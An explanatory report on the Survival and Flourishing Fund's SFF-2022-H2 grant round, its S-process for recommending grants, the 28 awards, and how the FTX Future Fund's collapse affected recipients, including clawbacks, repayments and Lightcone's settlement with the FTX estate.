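# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's late-2022 grant round and the FTX collapse

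## What was the SFF-2022-H2 round, and what happened to FTX's grantees while it ran?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps wealthy donors decide which charities to support, mainly those concerned with humanity's long-term survival. It calls itself a "virtual fund": it collects applications and recommends grants, and donors provide the money. Its main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI at UC Berkeley, set up SFF in 2019 with Tallinn's support and about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Critch also helped devise SFF's method, the "Simulation Process" or S-process. A changing group of independent assessors, called Recommenders, estimate what each further dollar would be worth to each applicant, and software combines their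 estimates with the donor's to produce recommended grant amounts.

SFF took applications for its SFF-2022-H2 round in August 2022. In November the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and the FTX Future Fund, a much larger funder of the same kinds of work, stopped paying. Many charities and researchers who depended on the Future Fund suddenly needed another donor. SFF had a round under way, but how much it could help them depended a good deal on timing.

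### The round as announced

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated in its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) that it would distribute about $8 million by the end of November 2022. Applications were due on August 30. SFF mentioned the priorities of its "largest funder in this round", wording that allowed for other donors, but Tallinn was the only Funder (SFF's word for a donor whose money a round allocates).

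The round's timing and size were routine. A year earlier, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), SFF had asked for applications by August 23 and planned to pay at the end of November. It estimated that round at $8 million to $12 million, with Jed McCaleb as a second donor beside Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that each of the four rounds of 2021 and 2022 distributed between $8 million and $10 million. SFF-2022-H2 distributed $10 million, a quarter above its estimate. The extra $2 million is weak evidence of a reaction to FTX, because both rounds of 2020 had also exceeded the top of their estimated ranges, by about a fifth each.

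Applicants who needed money quickly could ask for a Speculation Grant. A single person with a budget for these grants (a Speculator, called a "speculation grantor" in 2022) can approve one before the round ends. SFF later counts the grant against whatever the round recommends. An organisation had to apply and make the request by August 23, a week before the main deadline. Each Speculator could approve at most $200,000 for an applicant, and SFF warned that the sum would probably be smaller. The first money might arrive within a week of the request. SFF expected to decide most requests by September 7 and to pay out most of the money by October 11.

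SFF also welcomed late applications, but evaluators did not have to look at them, and late applicants could not get a Speculation Grant. Only existing charities could apply, so SFF sent people whose projects had no host institution to a sister programme, SFP, which handled smaller grants and service contracts.

### The Future Fund

The Future Fund was the arm of the FTX Foundation that paid for work on the long-term future. Most of the foundation's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with other major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. When it launched in late February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion. Even the lower figure was more than five times what SFF's two rounds distributed in 2022. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and the team included the philosopher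 William MacAskill, who co-founded effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give where their money will do the most good.

The team wanted to test ways of giving away a lot of money quickly. It began with an open call, which ran for three weeks until March 21 and drew about 1,700 applications. It also tried "regranting", in which it gave more than a hundred outside people discretionary budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them propose grants. The staff screened these proposals mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. They also picked some grants themselves.

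By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, took this total from archived copies of the fund's deleted website. Regranting accounted for 168 of the 262 but only about $31 million. Staff chose 25, worth about $73 million, and the open call made up the rest.

People often give the fund's final total as about $160 million. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, attributed that figure to the fund itself, as the sum it had awarded by September 1, 2022. It is consistent with the June total, because the fund then expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon. It would be wrong to call it the amount lost, because an award did not always end in a payment, or even in an agreed grant. In Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red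 Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*, published at the end of November 2022, two organisations described turning the fund down. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had refused $7.5 million after checking the donor. The research organisation MITRE had decided against finalising $485,000 and asked the fund to take the grant off its website. If the $160 million includes offers like these, it somewhat overstates the fund's commitments. It also stops ten weeks before the collapse, so it leaves out anything the fund promised in September and October.

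The amount still unpaid at the end is less certain. Bloomberg News cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter who put it at about $90 million, which would be more than half of everything awarded by September. The share might be so high because some grants were to be paid in instalments, but the figure comes from only one source, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown.

### The resignation

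FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. US prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

The Future Fund's team almost certainly resigned on Thursday, November 10, the day before the filing. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) gave that date, though Kahn put the resignation on Friday the 11th. The signatories wrote that they had resigned "earlier today" in a letter posted on an effective altruism forum and time-stamped 02:04 on November 11. That was still Thursday evening in the United States if the forum's clock used universal time.

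In that letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) told grantees that the team could no longer process grants and that there were likely "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They also had "fundamental questions" about whether the businesses behind the money were legitimate. They gave no amounts or names, only an email address and an offer to answer questions in a personal capacity as best they could. Grantees could be fairly sure that unpaid money wasn't coming, but the letter gave no guidance on whether money already in the bank was safe to spend.

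### Who lost what

A grantee could be affected in three ways, and the differences matter for anyone trying to work out how much help was needed.

In the simplest case, the fund had promised a grant but not yet paid it. Howcroft reported that Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022 after winning a $158,000 grant from the Future Fund. It was to cover tuition of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived by November, but he expected it before his first end-of-term bill, and when he saw the news about FTX he did not at first realize it affected him. His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on February 1. SFF's round could not have helped him whatever its timing, because it was for charities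 and he was an individual student. The same was probably true of many smaller grantees. Another student, who had received a Future Fund grant, guessed from online groups that hundreds of university students had funding of between $10,000 and $50,000.

Other grantees had received their money but feared having to give it back. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate can try to recover some of what the company paid out beforehand, which is called a clawback. Howcroft gave the window under US law as the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX reaches back to August 13, 2022. The charity 1Day Sooner had received $350,000 that August for work on pandemic preparedness and vaccine access. A spokesperson told Bloomberg News that it had not spent the money and had no immediate plans to. The grant therefore no longer added to the charity's runway, the time it could keep operating on the money it held.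 A $25,000 grant from May was outside the 90 days, but it had come from North Dimension Inc., one of the companies in the bankruptcy, and 1Day Sooner had already spent it.

This uncertainty continued long after SFF's round was due to finish. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month. It threatened legal action but did not name the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. FTX had two years from the filing to bring a claim, and Felger expected many recipients to wait and see how the case went.

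Other organisations had received and spent a grant and were counting on another. Their losses are very hard to trace because they had no contract for the next grant and nothing to return. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invited applications from Future Fund grantees in its own fields. It asked for those who had never received some or all of their money, those who wanted to set money aside to return it, and anyone "otherwise affected". A lost renewal had no category of its own and would have to go under the last one, for which Open Philanthropy gave the example of a group expecting a share of somebody else's grant. No total for lost renewals exists, and it is hard to see how anyone could compile one.

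An organisation could also be in two of these positions at once. The news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, a foundation that Bankman-Fried had set up with his brother and that was separate from the Future Fund. ProPublica received the first instalment in February 2022. Its managers told staff, in an email that Kahn saw, that the foundation had put the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold.

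### The two calendars

| Date | SFF-2022-H2 | FTX and the Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Late February 2022 | | Future Fund launches |
| March 21 | | Open call closes |
| June | | Total reaches $132 million |
| August 13 | | Start of the 90-day clawback window |
| August 23 | Last day to request a Speculation Grant | |
| August 30 | Applications due | |
| September 1 | | Awards reach about $160 million |
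| September 7 | Target for most Speculation Grant decisions | |
| October 11 | Target for paying most Speculation Grants | |
| November 10 | | Future Fund team resigns |
| November 11 | | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| End of November | Target for distributing the round's money | |
| February 5, 2023 | | FTX asks recipients to return payments |
| No public date | Recommenders' meetings; publication of results | |

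Seventy-two days passed between SFF's deadline and the resignation, so an organisation that first found itself short of money in November had missed the deadline. The fast option was also closed. The organisation could still send in a late application and hope that a Recommender would choose to read it, with less than three weeks left before SFF planned to pay out the grants.

SFF set the round's size, deadline and rules while the Future Fund was still one of the most generous donors in the field, so the round was not designed as a rescue. Separate efforts to help FTX's grantees included Open Philanthropy's special application form and Tallinn's decision to double the budgets for Speculation Grants, announced in *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*.

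The rules gave some chance of extra help to organisations that had applied to SFF in August for ordinary reasons and then lost FTX money while they waited. SFF explained in its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) that the six Recommenders revised their numbers as they talked to one another during the round, and that the Funder could make final adjustments. A Recommender who knew that an applicant had just lost a large grant could have placed a higher value on the next dollar given to it. Tallinn could have done something similar directly.

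Whether anyone did so depends on when the Recommenders finished, and SFF does not appear to have published that. Its results page is undated and gives no dates for their meetings, and its list of rounds places the results only under 2022. Payment was planned for the end of November, so the last decisions could easily have come after November 10th, but that is a guess from the schedule. They could equally have come in October, when FTX still looked sound to most people. The end of November was not a firm deadline either, since SFF warned that some listed grants might fall through and that it might add others later.

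## How were the grants decided, and who received what?

Six people served as Recommenders in SFF-2022-H2. Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant let the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their names, and the other three stayed anonymous. They did not vote on applications or agree on a joint ranking.

### The S-process step by step

A Recommender gives each application a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant has already received in the round. The curve usually falls, because a charity's first $50,000 might pay its only researcher while its tenth $50,000 might sit in the bank.

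The Recommenders then compared notes, argued and revised their value functions. Meanwhile Tallinn, the Funder, entered a similar function for each of the six Recommenders, stating how much he valued letting that person direct the next dollar. A Recommender whose reasoning impressed him could direct more of the money.

The software uses both sets of curves to simulate the results of different budgets and different levels of trust in each Recommender, hence the name "Simulation Process". Oliver Habryka, who helped build the system, said in a 2026 conversation with the software entrepreneur Austin Chen that it appeals to donors because the Funder decides last. A donor can see which charities would get another million dollars before committing it, and can then give less than planned or pull out.

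Habryka was describing the process in general. In 2022-H2, Tallinn could adjust the results and also make grants that the process had not endorsed at all. SFF published only the final amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether a given figure reflects a Recommender's enthusiasm or a late change by Tallinn.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a Funder has $100,000 to give and trusts two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $50,000. Two charities have applied, one that tracks asteroids and one that stockpiles vaccines. Ana thinks the asteroid charity is the best applicant in the round, but Ben thinks it is useless. Both like the vaccine charity. Each Recommender's score for a charity falls linearly as the charity receives more money.

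| Value of the next dollar | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid charity, before any grant | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Asteroid charity, after $50,000 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Vaccine charity, before any grant | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Vaccine charity, after $50,000 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Vaccine charity, after $100,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the Funder averaged the scores, the vaccine charity would get all $100,000, because even then its next dollar would have an average score of 6, and the asteroid charity's average score is never above 5.

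In the S-process, Ana and Ben instead take simulated turns, each giving $1,000 to the charity they currently score highest. Ben always picks vaccines. Ana starts with asteroids, which she scores at 10, against 8 for vaccines. Her score for asteroids falls to 8 by the time her money runs out, but Ben's grants have by then lowered her score for vaccines to 7, so she never switches. Each charity ends up with $50,000.

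Ben's low opinion of the asteroid charity did not affect its grant. To stop the grant, he would have had to change Ana's mind or persuade the Funder to trust her less. If the Funder had let Ana direct only $20,000, the charity would have received $20,000.

Ana also has a reason to misreport her views. If she liked vaccines best but expected Ben to pay for them, she could score them low and save her whole share for asteroids. Habryka gave this as one reason for the Funder to go last, since somebody has to check whether Recommenders are underrating charities they expect others to fund. The software described to Chen includes an artificial Recommender that averages everybody's values, which a donor who prefers consensus can follow. It is unclear whether Tallinn had that option in 2022.

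### A Recommender's account of the 2021 round

No long insider account of 2022-H2 seems to exist, but there is one of the round held a year earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Tallinn, McCaleb and The Casey and Family Foundation as the three Funders for that earlier round. Habryka, Beth Barnes and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz were the three of the round's six Recommenders who went public. The membership and the money differed from 2022-H2, but SFF described the method in almost the same words.

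*Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* describes four meetings of several hours each, plus many hours of reading and calls with applicants. The software showed where Recommenders disagreed most, and they voted on which of those disagreements to discuss. They locked their numbers late in the last scheduled meeting. The Recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

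The group allocated $9.6 million, and Zvi thought it had far too little time to do this well. Only some applicants were investigated, usually briefly and by one person, so earlier impressions and personal acquaintance counted for a lot. Some six- and seven-figure grants had, in his words, "remarkably little backing those decisions up". He praised the other Recommenders for their honesty and effort, and mostly blamed the lack of time.

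In 2021 a Recommender set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money became useless, and how much the line between them bent. By default the line was straight, so an applicant with a believable use for $1 million still scored half its starting value at $500,000. An applicant that could use only $100,000 was hard to fund in full, because its score reached zero at that amount. Zvi advised applicants to ask for a lot.

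That advice came from a time when money was plentiful, much of it from crypto. The Recommenders could also assign value to an imaginary applicant called "hold", which meant keeping the money for a later round. Zvi thought that any one of the six, given the whole budget, would have handed back a substantial part of it. They came close to spending everything only because their lists were combined. Under those conditions, applicants were judged more on a pass-or-fail basis than by rank. Passing would presumably have been harder in a round where many good applicants had just lost another donor.

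Zvi's experience also shows how one enthusiast can influence grants in practice. He couldn't find enough applicants that excited him, so he recruited Emergent Ventures India, a programme that backs promising individuals. It received $115,000. He also thought the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on ways to feed people after a nuclear war, was an excellent investment. Others in the group doubted how much money it could use well, but it still received $979,000.

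His main objection to the method was that it treats "not very good" and "actively harmful" as the same opinion. With six people choosing, a project that five of them think is dangerous can still get money from the sixth. He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values, and first funding whatever most of them would fund on their own. The argument for keeping the rule is that unusual projects rarely win over a whole committee, and that averaging would have favored applicants nobody objected to. The 2021 group relied on persuasion to manage the risk of funding harmful projects, and several applicants lost support after other Recommenders called them harmful.

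### The 28 awards

The 2022-H2 awards were all for "general support", so recipients could decide how to spend the money. SFF did not sort the awards by subject, and several would fit under more than one heading. The largest group below is alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The last column shows money SFF had already approved through Speculation Grants.

| Kind of work and group total | Recipient | What it does | Award | Speculation Grant |
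|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment, $3,191,000 | Alignment Research Center | Alignment research | $2,179,000 | |
| | Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) | Alignment research | $524,000 | |
| | Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs | Work on whether alignment is impossible | $170,000 | |
| | BERI-CHAI collaboration | Support for an AI centre at UC Berkeley | $168,000 | |
| | BERI-ALL Collaboration | Support for academic AI researchers | $150,000 | |
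| AI strategy and policy, $1,052,000 | AI Impacts | Research on how AI may develop | $546,000 | |
| | SaferAI | AI risk and standards | $214,000 | |
| | Legal Priorities Project | Legal research on long-term risks | $115,000 | |
| | The Future Society | AI policy | $84,000 | |
| | Modeling Cooperation | Models of competition over AI | $83,000 | |
| | Oxford China Policy Lab | Research on China policy | $10,000 | $13,645 |
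| Rationality and effective altruism, $2,039,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forum LessWrong | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Workshops on reasoning | $450,000 | |
| | Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research | Housing for people on altruistic projects | $224,000 | |
| | Longview Philanthropy | Advice for large donors | $200,000 | |
| | Rationality Meetups | Local groups | $140,000 | $140,000 |
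| | Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Independent research | $25,000 | $13,680 |
| Science and technology, $853,000 | Topos Institute | Mathematics and its applications | $653,000 | |
| | PARPA | Privately run technology research | $200,000 | |
| Elections and public debate, $751,000 | The Center for Election Science | Voting reform | $437,000 | $50,000 |
| | Constructive Dialogue Institute | Conversation across political divides | $196,000 | |
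| | Unite America Institute | Election reform | $68,000 | |
| | The Society Library | Maps of public arguments | $50,000 | |
| Other causes, $909,000 | Pronatalist.org | Campaign for higher birth rates | $482,000 | $50,000 |
| | ALLFED | Food supply after disasters | $427,000 | |
| Unclear from SFF's list, $754,000 | Whylome | Not stated | $345,000 | |
| | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Not stated | $309,000 | |
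| | Scholarship Workshop | Not stated | $100,000 | |
| Total | 28 awards | | $9,549,000 | $667,325 |

The listed awards total about $450,000 less than the $10 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reported distributing. The simplest explanation is rounding, but the list may also omit some grants, since SFF says it covers "most" of the final recommendations.

The Alignment Research Center received 23% of the listed money. Together, it and Lightcone, which received $1 million, accounted for a third. The median award was $200,000. SFF did not explain individual amounts. If the process alone set the Alignment Research Center's grant, at least one Recommender with enough money to direct must have thought that giving the center more, even after it had been allocated a large sum, was worth more than giving most other applicants their first dollars. Tallinn could also have raised the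 amount himself.

AI work accounts for 44% of the total. The rest is surprisingly varied for a fund concerned with humanity's survival. Pronatalist.org got more than ALLFED, and more than the Center for Election Science, which promotes a different voting method. Such variety is to be expected from a method that rewards individual enthusiasm, and SFF warned that the awards don't represent the group's average opinion. Still, attributing any particular grant to a single Recommender would be a guess.

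SFF marks a grant with an asterisk when a Recommender wants to disown it publicly, and this round had no asterisks. This is fairly weak evidence that the Recommenders agreed, because one might think a grant poor but not want to embarrass the recipient or a colleague. In 2021, a single objector could keep a grant off the public list, though not stop it, until the group unanimously gave up that power. Zvi explained that leaving the veto unused would have looked like an endorsement.

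Because half the group is anonymous, outsiders cannot easily check for conflicts of interest. In 2021 the Recommenders declared their conflicts, voted on them, and could not fund an organisation from which they were recused. Zvi had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone, and thought this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. Even if the 2022 group did the same, outsiders can check only the three members who gave their names.

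Many recipients had no charity of their own and received the money through a host. CFAR hosted Lightcone, Rationality Meetups and Van Nostrand, so it received $1.615 million in total, including its own award. Longview's money went to the Effective Ventures Foundation, and SFF's list describes it as general support of that foundation, not of Longview.

Only five recipients were also on the 2021-H2 list. ALLFED's award fell by more than half, Lightcone's and Topos's rose, and Modeling Cooperation got $83,000 both times. The 2022 round had different Recommenders and one Funder instead of three, so some awards would have changed even if the applicants' needs had not. A larger award in 2022 was therefore not necessarily compensation for money lost elsewhere.

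### The six Speculation Grants

Six recipients had Speculation Grants before the round finished, totaling about $667,000. Under SFF's rule, a recipient would end up with the larger of its Speculation Grant and the round's recommendation. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in 2025, expresses the same rule as a further payment of max(0, Z − Y), where Y is the Speculation Grant and Z is the round's recommendation.

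Lightcone had been awarded $400,000 early and was recommended for $1 million in the round, so SFF owed it another $600,000. Oxford China Policy Lab had been awarded $13,645 early, more than the $10,000 recommended, so it kept the full amount and got nothing more. A Speculation Grant works as a guaranteed minimum, even if the Recommenders later think less of the applicant than the Speculator did. After these deductions, SFF still had about $8.9 million of the listed awards to pay when the round ended.

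If SFF kept to its cap of $200,000 per Speculator, at least two people must have approved Lightcone's grant. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, designed the Speculation Grants programme with Critch, but nothing published suggests that he approved the grant to his own organisation. Three of the six grants, totalling 83% of the money, went to projects hosted by CFAR.

The round's recipients may have received other fast grants besides these six. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* separately lists grants from the programme it began in 2022, when about 20 Speculators had roughly $4 million between them. The list includes $110,000 for PARPA and $50,000 for Topos but none of the six grants above. The entries are undated, and SFF may have counted those two grants against another round or made them after this one.

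If the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept to its timetable, it paid out most of the expedited money a month before FTX's bankruptcy, though it has not published the payment dates. The requests were due in August, so they can't have been a response to the collapse.

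## Which recipients had FTX money at stake, and did the round fill the gap?

At least nine of the 28 recipients had also won grants from FTX's foundation. The five that have publicly described their FTX grants had all received the money before the collapse, so SFF was not replacing missed payments to them. They risked having to return the money and receiving no more from the foundation.

Comparing SFF's awards with the list of grants on the Future Fund's website shows only part of the overlap. A surviving copy of the list has 112 entries, fewer than half of the grants the fund had made by June. Every entry is dated July 27, 2022, so the list doesn't show when the fund made each grant. It includes AI Impacts, the Center for Election Science, the Legal Priorities Project, Lightcone and Longview. The Alignment Research Center, CEEALAR (the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research), the Topos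 Institute and Elizabeth Van Nostrand are missing from it, but their FTX grants are public because they wrote about them. Other recipients may have had FTX money without disclosing it.

| Recipient | FTX money and its purpose | SFF award | What became of the FTX money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI experts | $546,000 | No public statement known |
| Alignment Research Center | $1,250,000, purpose not stated | $2,179,000 | Set it aside, then returned it less expenses |
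| CEEALAR | $125,000, about a year's costs | $224,000 | Received it and feared a clawback |
| Center for Election Science | $300,000 for state ballot initiatives | $437,000 | No public statement known |
| Legal Priorities Project | $480,000 for new hires, outreach and a summer institute; $700,000 for a year's running costs | $115,000 | No public statement known |
| Lightcone | $2,000,000 on the public list, about $4 million in all | $1,000,000 | Spent most of it, then settled for $1.7 million |
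| Longview | $15,000,000 to pass on to other projects | $200,000 | Its host repaid all its FTX money from 2022 |
| Topos Institute | $30,000 for a research retreat | $653,000 | Began returning it within days |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | $33,000 to find and train research analysts | $25,000 | Spent about 80% and tried to return the rest |

The Future Fund awarded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) $100,000 towards a second operations employee. BERI would be a tenth recipient, but SFF's three awards through it, worth $328,000, were for projects that it hosted.

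The Fund for Alignment Research, ALLFED and Scholarship Workshop are not on the Future Fund's list, and none of them seems to have announced an FTX grant. This is only weak evidence that they had no FTX grants, because so many grants are missing from the list. Scholarship Workshop is especially hard to check because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives only its name and its host, the Players Philanthropy Fund. CFAR is not on the list under its own name either, but it received Lightcone's FTX money as Lightcone's host.

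### How much of the round went to FTX grantees

Seven of the nine had FTX grants of more than $100,000: AI Impacts, the Alignment Research Center, CEEALAR, the Center for Election Science, the Legal Priorities Project, Lightcone and Longview. Together they received $4.701 million from SFF, or 49% of the listed total. Adding Topos and Van Nostrand brings this to $5.379 million, or 56%. Including everything else that went through BERI or CFAR would raise the share to 66%, but those other projects may have shared only a host with an FTX grantee.

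The Alignment Research Center's award makes up almost half of the 49%. The other six recipients received 26% of the round.

The recipients' applications were presumably submitted by SFF's August deadline, when FTX still looked healthy, so they were probably not requests to replace lost FTX money. These include the applications that led to about $464,000 in Speculation Grants to Lightcone, the Center for Election Science and Van Nostrand.

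A large overlap was likely in any case. Both funders favoured AI safety, rationality and work on the long-term future, and those fields had a limited number of established organisations. The Future Fund had spent 2022 funding as many of them as it could find. If half the plausible applicants had FTX grants, choosing recipients without regard to FTX would have produced about the same 49%.

The sizes of the awards don't suggest that SFF was compensating recipients for lost FTX money either. Topos received about 22 times its FTX grant from SFF, while the Legal Priorities Project received a tenth of its two FTX grants combined. If the Future Fund had never paid the $700,000 meant for a year of the project's running costs, SFF's $115,000 would have covered about two months of them. Longview received just over 1% of its FTX amount, but the comparison is unfair because the $15 million was for Longview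 to give away and SFF's award was for general support. These figures don't rule out some adjustment for FTX losses, because a grant's size is a poor measure of the loss if the Future Fund had already paid it, and nobody has published the payment dates for most of these grants.

It is also impossible to tell whether losing FTX money improved an applicant's chances. SFF does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so the success rate among those who lost FTX money is unknown. No organisation seems to have said publicly that it lost FTX money and was then turned down in this round.

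### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center, which received the round's largest award, does not seem to have been in financial trouble. It said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year and had not spent most of it. The center thought the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and planned to set it aside until it could work out how to return it responsibly.

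The center called this "a particularly straightforward decision" because it had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants and were less likely to raise more money. In 2024 it said it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

It did not name the other supporters. One was very likely Open Philanthropy, whose grants database lists a November 2022 award to the center for exactly $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy described the award as two years of general support, following an earlier grant in March, and did not mention FTX. Given the identical amount and the timing, the best guess is that the award was meant to replace the FTX money, but it could be a coincidence, since Open Philanthropy might have been considering a second grant before the collapse.

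If Open Philanthropy did replace the FTX grant, SFF's $2.179 million was additional funding. The two awards total $3.429 million, about 2.7 times what the center gave back. Tallinn may also have been one of the supporters the center had in mind, but even then most of SFF's award would have been new money.

### CEEALAR

CEEALAR needed the money much more, though mostly for other reasons. Formerly called the EA Hotel, it provides free or subsidised rooms and meals in Blackpool, England, to people studying or working on altruistic projects.

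In *CEEALAR: 2022 Update*, posted on December 13, the charity wrote that the Future Fund's $125,000 had arrived in May and was its largest grant so far. The grant was worth about a year of runway, but CEEALAR had recently been down to about four months, which it blamed on energy prices, general inflation, and higher spending on salaries and building repairs. After SFF awarded it $224,000, CEEALAR expected to have 18 to 20 months of runway at its current spending, or 12 to 15 if it hired another manager, overhauled its energy systems and expanded to 25 guests.

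FTX's collapse also created a risk that the grant would have to be returned. The May grant was too early for the 90-day clawback window, but commenters on the update pointed out that the estate could still bring a "fraudulent transfer" claim over payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy. It would have to show either that FTX had meant to cheat its creditors, or that FTX had received too little in return for the money while it was insolvent. The second test is awkward for charities, because a donor doesn't normally get anything of equal value back. One commenter thought that recovering a small grant from a foreign charity might not be worth the estate's legal costs.

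By CEEALAR's estimates, SFF's award covered 14 to 16 months of operations, so a $125,000 clawback would have taken away about eight or nine months of funding. The charity could have survived that with SFF's money, but probably not without it. It intended to follow whatever consensus emerged on voluntarily returning unspent grants. It also disclosed that two of its trustees were FTX creditors who had lost significant amounts. The accounts in CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23*, which cover the year to October 2023, show no repayment to FTX.

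The relief lasted about a year. CEEALAR's founder, Greg Colbourn, finished renovating the building next door in spring 2023, and the charity expanded into it. In late 2023 CEEALAR announced that it had won no money in the latest round from SFF, which had been its largest donor. The charity again had less than four months of runway, roughly what its estimate for an expanded hotel implied. Colbourn offered to match up to £25,000 in donations.

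Small gifts from former guests and supporters kept the hotel open into 2024. When it had just over a month of money left, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave it an emergency grant, enough to last until the end of the year. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund then funded it for 2025.

### Lightcone and CFAR

Lightcone had received about twice as much from FTX as the public list shows. Habryka later put the total at around $4 million in grants, all paid during 2022. By November, Lightcone had spent almost all of it on a shared office in Berkeley, the forum LessWrong and a related forum for AI alignment research. FTX had also covered a $1 million deposit for Lightcone's purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone turned into a conference venue called Lighthaven. The sale closed on November 4, a week before the bankruptcy. By Habryka's account, the deposit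 stayed with the escrow company handling the sale, and Lightcone never owned the money.

SFF's $1 million did not close the gap this left. Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023, after paying for renovations, and was in the red until around the third quarter. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Habryka wrote that it shrank in 2023 from costing $8 million a year to costing $3 million. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, one of the Funders in SFF's 2021 round, each gave it $1 million that year.

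Some of the shrinking had causes other than a lack of funds. Lightcone closed the shared office, and *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* quotes Habryka's explanation that he had been losing trust in the whole field the office served. He had doubts before FTX collapsed, but the collapse gave them "a substantial boost". More money from SFF might not have saved the office.

On May 13, 2024, FTX's estate sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court to get its money back, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The defendants were CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation. CFAR was sued as Lightcone's host, and the estate did not distinguish between the two. A judgment could presumably have been collected from money that CFAR held for its own work, including its separate award from SFF.

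Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) put the demand at $4.9 million, made up of $2 million in March 2022 and $2.9 million in 14 transfers up to October. Protos treated the hotel deposit as a further $1 million, but the estate had probably counted it already, since Habryka's $4 million in grants plus the deposit comes to about the same total. The court filings described the deposit as an unpaid loan and also mentioned a $1.5 million grant that FTX had approved in October. It is unclear whether FTX paid all of that grant before it collapsed, so Lightcone might be the only recipient in the round with a promise still outstanding.

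The estate complained that CFAR had ignored it for months in 2023. Habryka admitted to ignoring some of its messages on the advice of several lawyers, and came to think the advice was "kind of a mistake". He had asked SFF and Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined. SFF did not say whether its 2023 grant was for that purpose, and the grant was barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities. Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, most of what it had. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer.

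Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million, which Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided. Habryka described the settlement as around half of what Lightcone had received from FTX, though it is nearer 43% of the $4 million. Legal fees took up another 15%.

Most of Tallinn's help was an advance. He would pay Lightcone only half of what future SFF rounds recommended for it until he had withheld $1.29 million. Lightcone did not have to make up the remaining $410,000 or so. Some of SFF's later support for Lightcone would in effect go to FTX's creditors, for work that Lightcone had finished in 2022.

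### The other repayments

Charities that still had the money, or had a donor willing to cover it, generally gave everything back. Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that hosted Longview, paid the estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate*. The money came either from the original FTX grants or from donors who had agreed to let it be used for the settlement. Effective Ventures said that its projects could carry on, so the settlement probably did not use any of SFF's $200,000. BERI also repaid in full after settlement talks, according to *BERI returns all FTX funds*.

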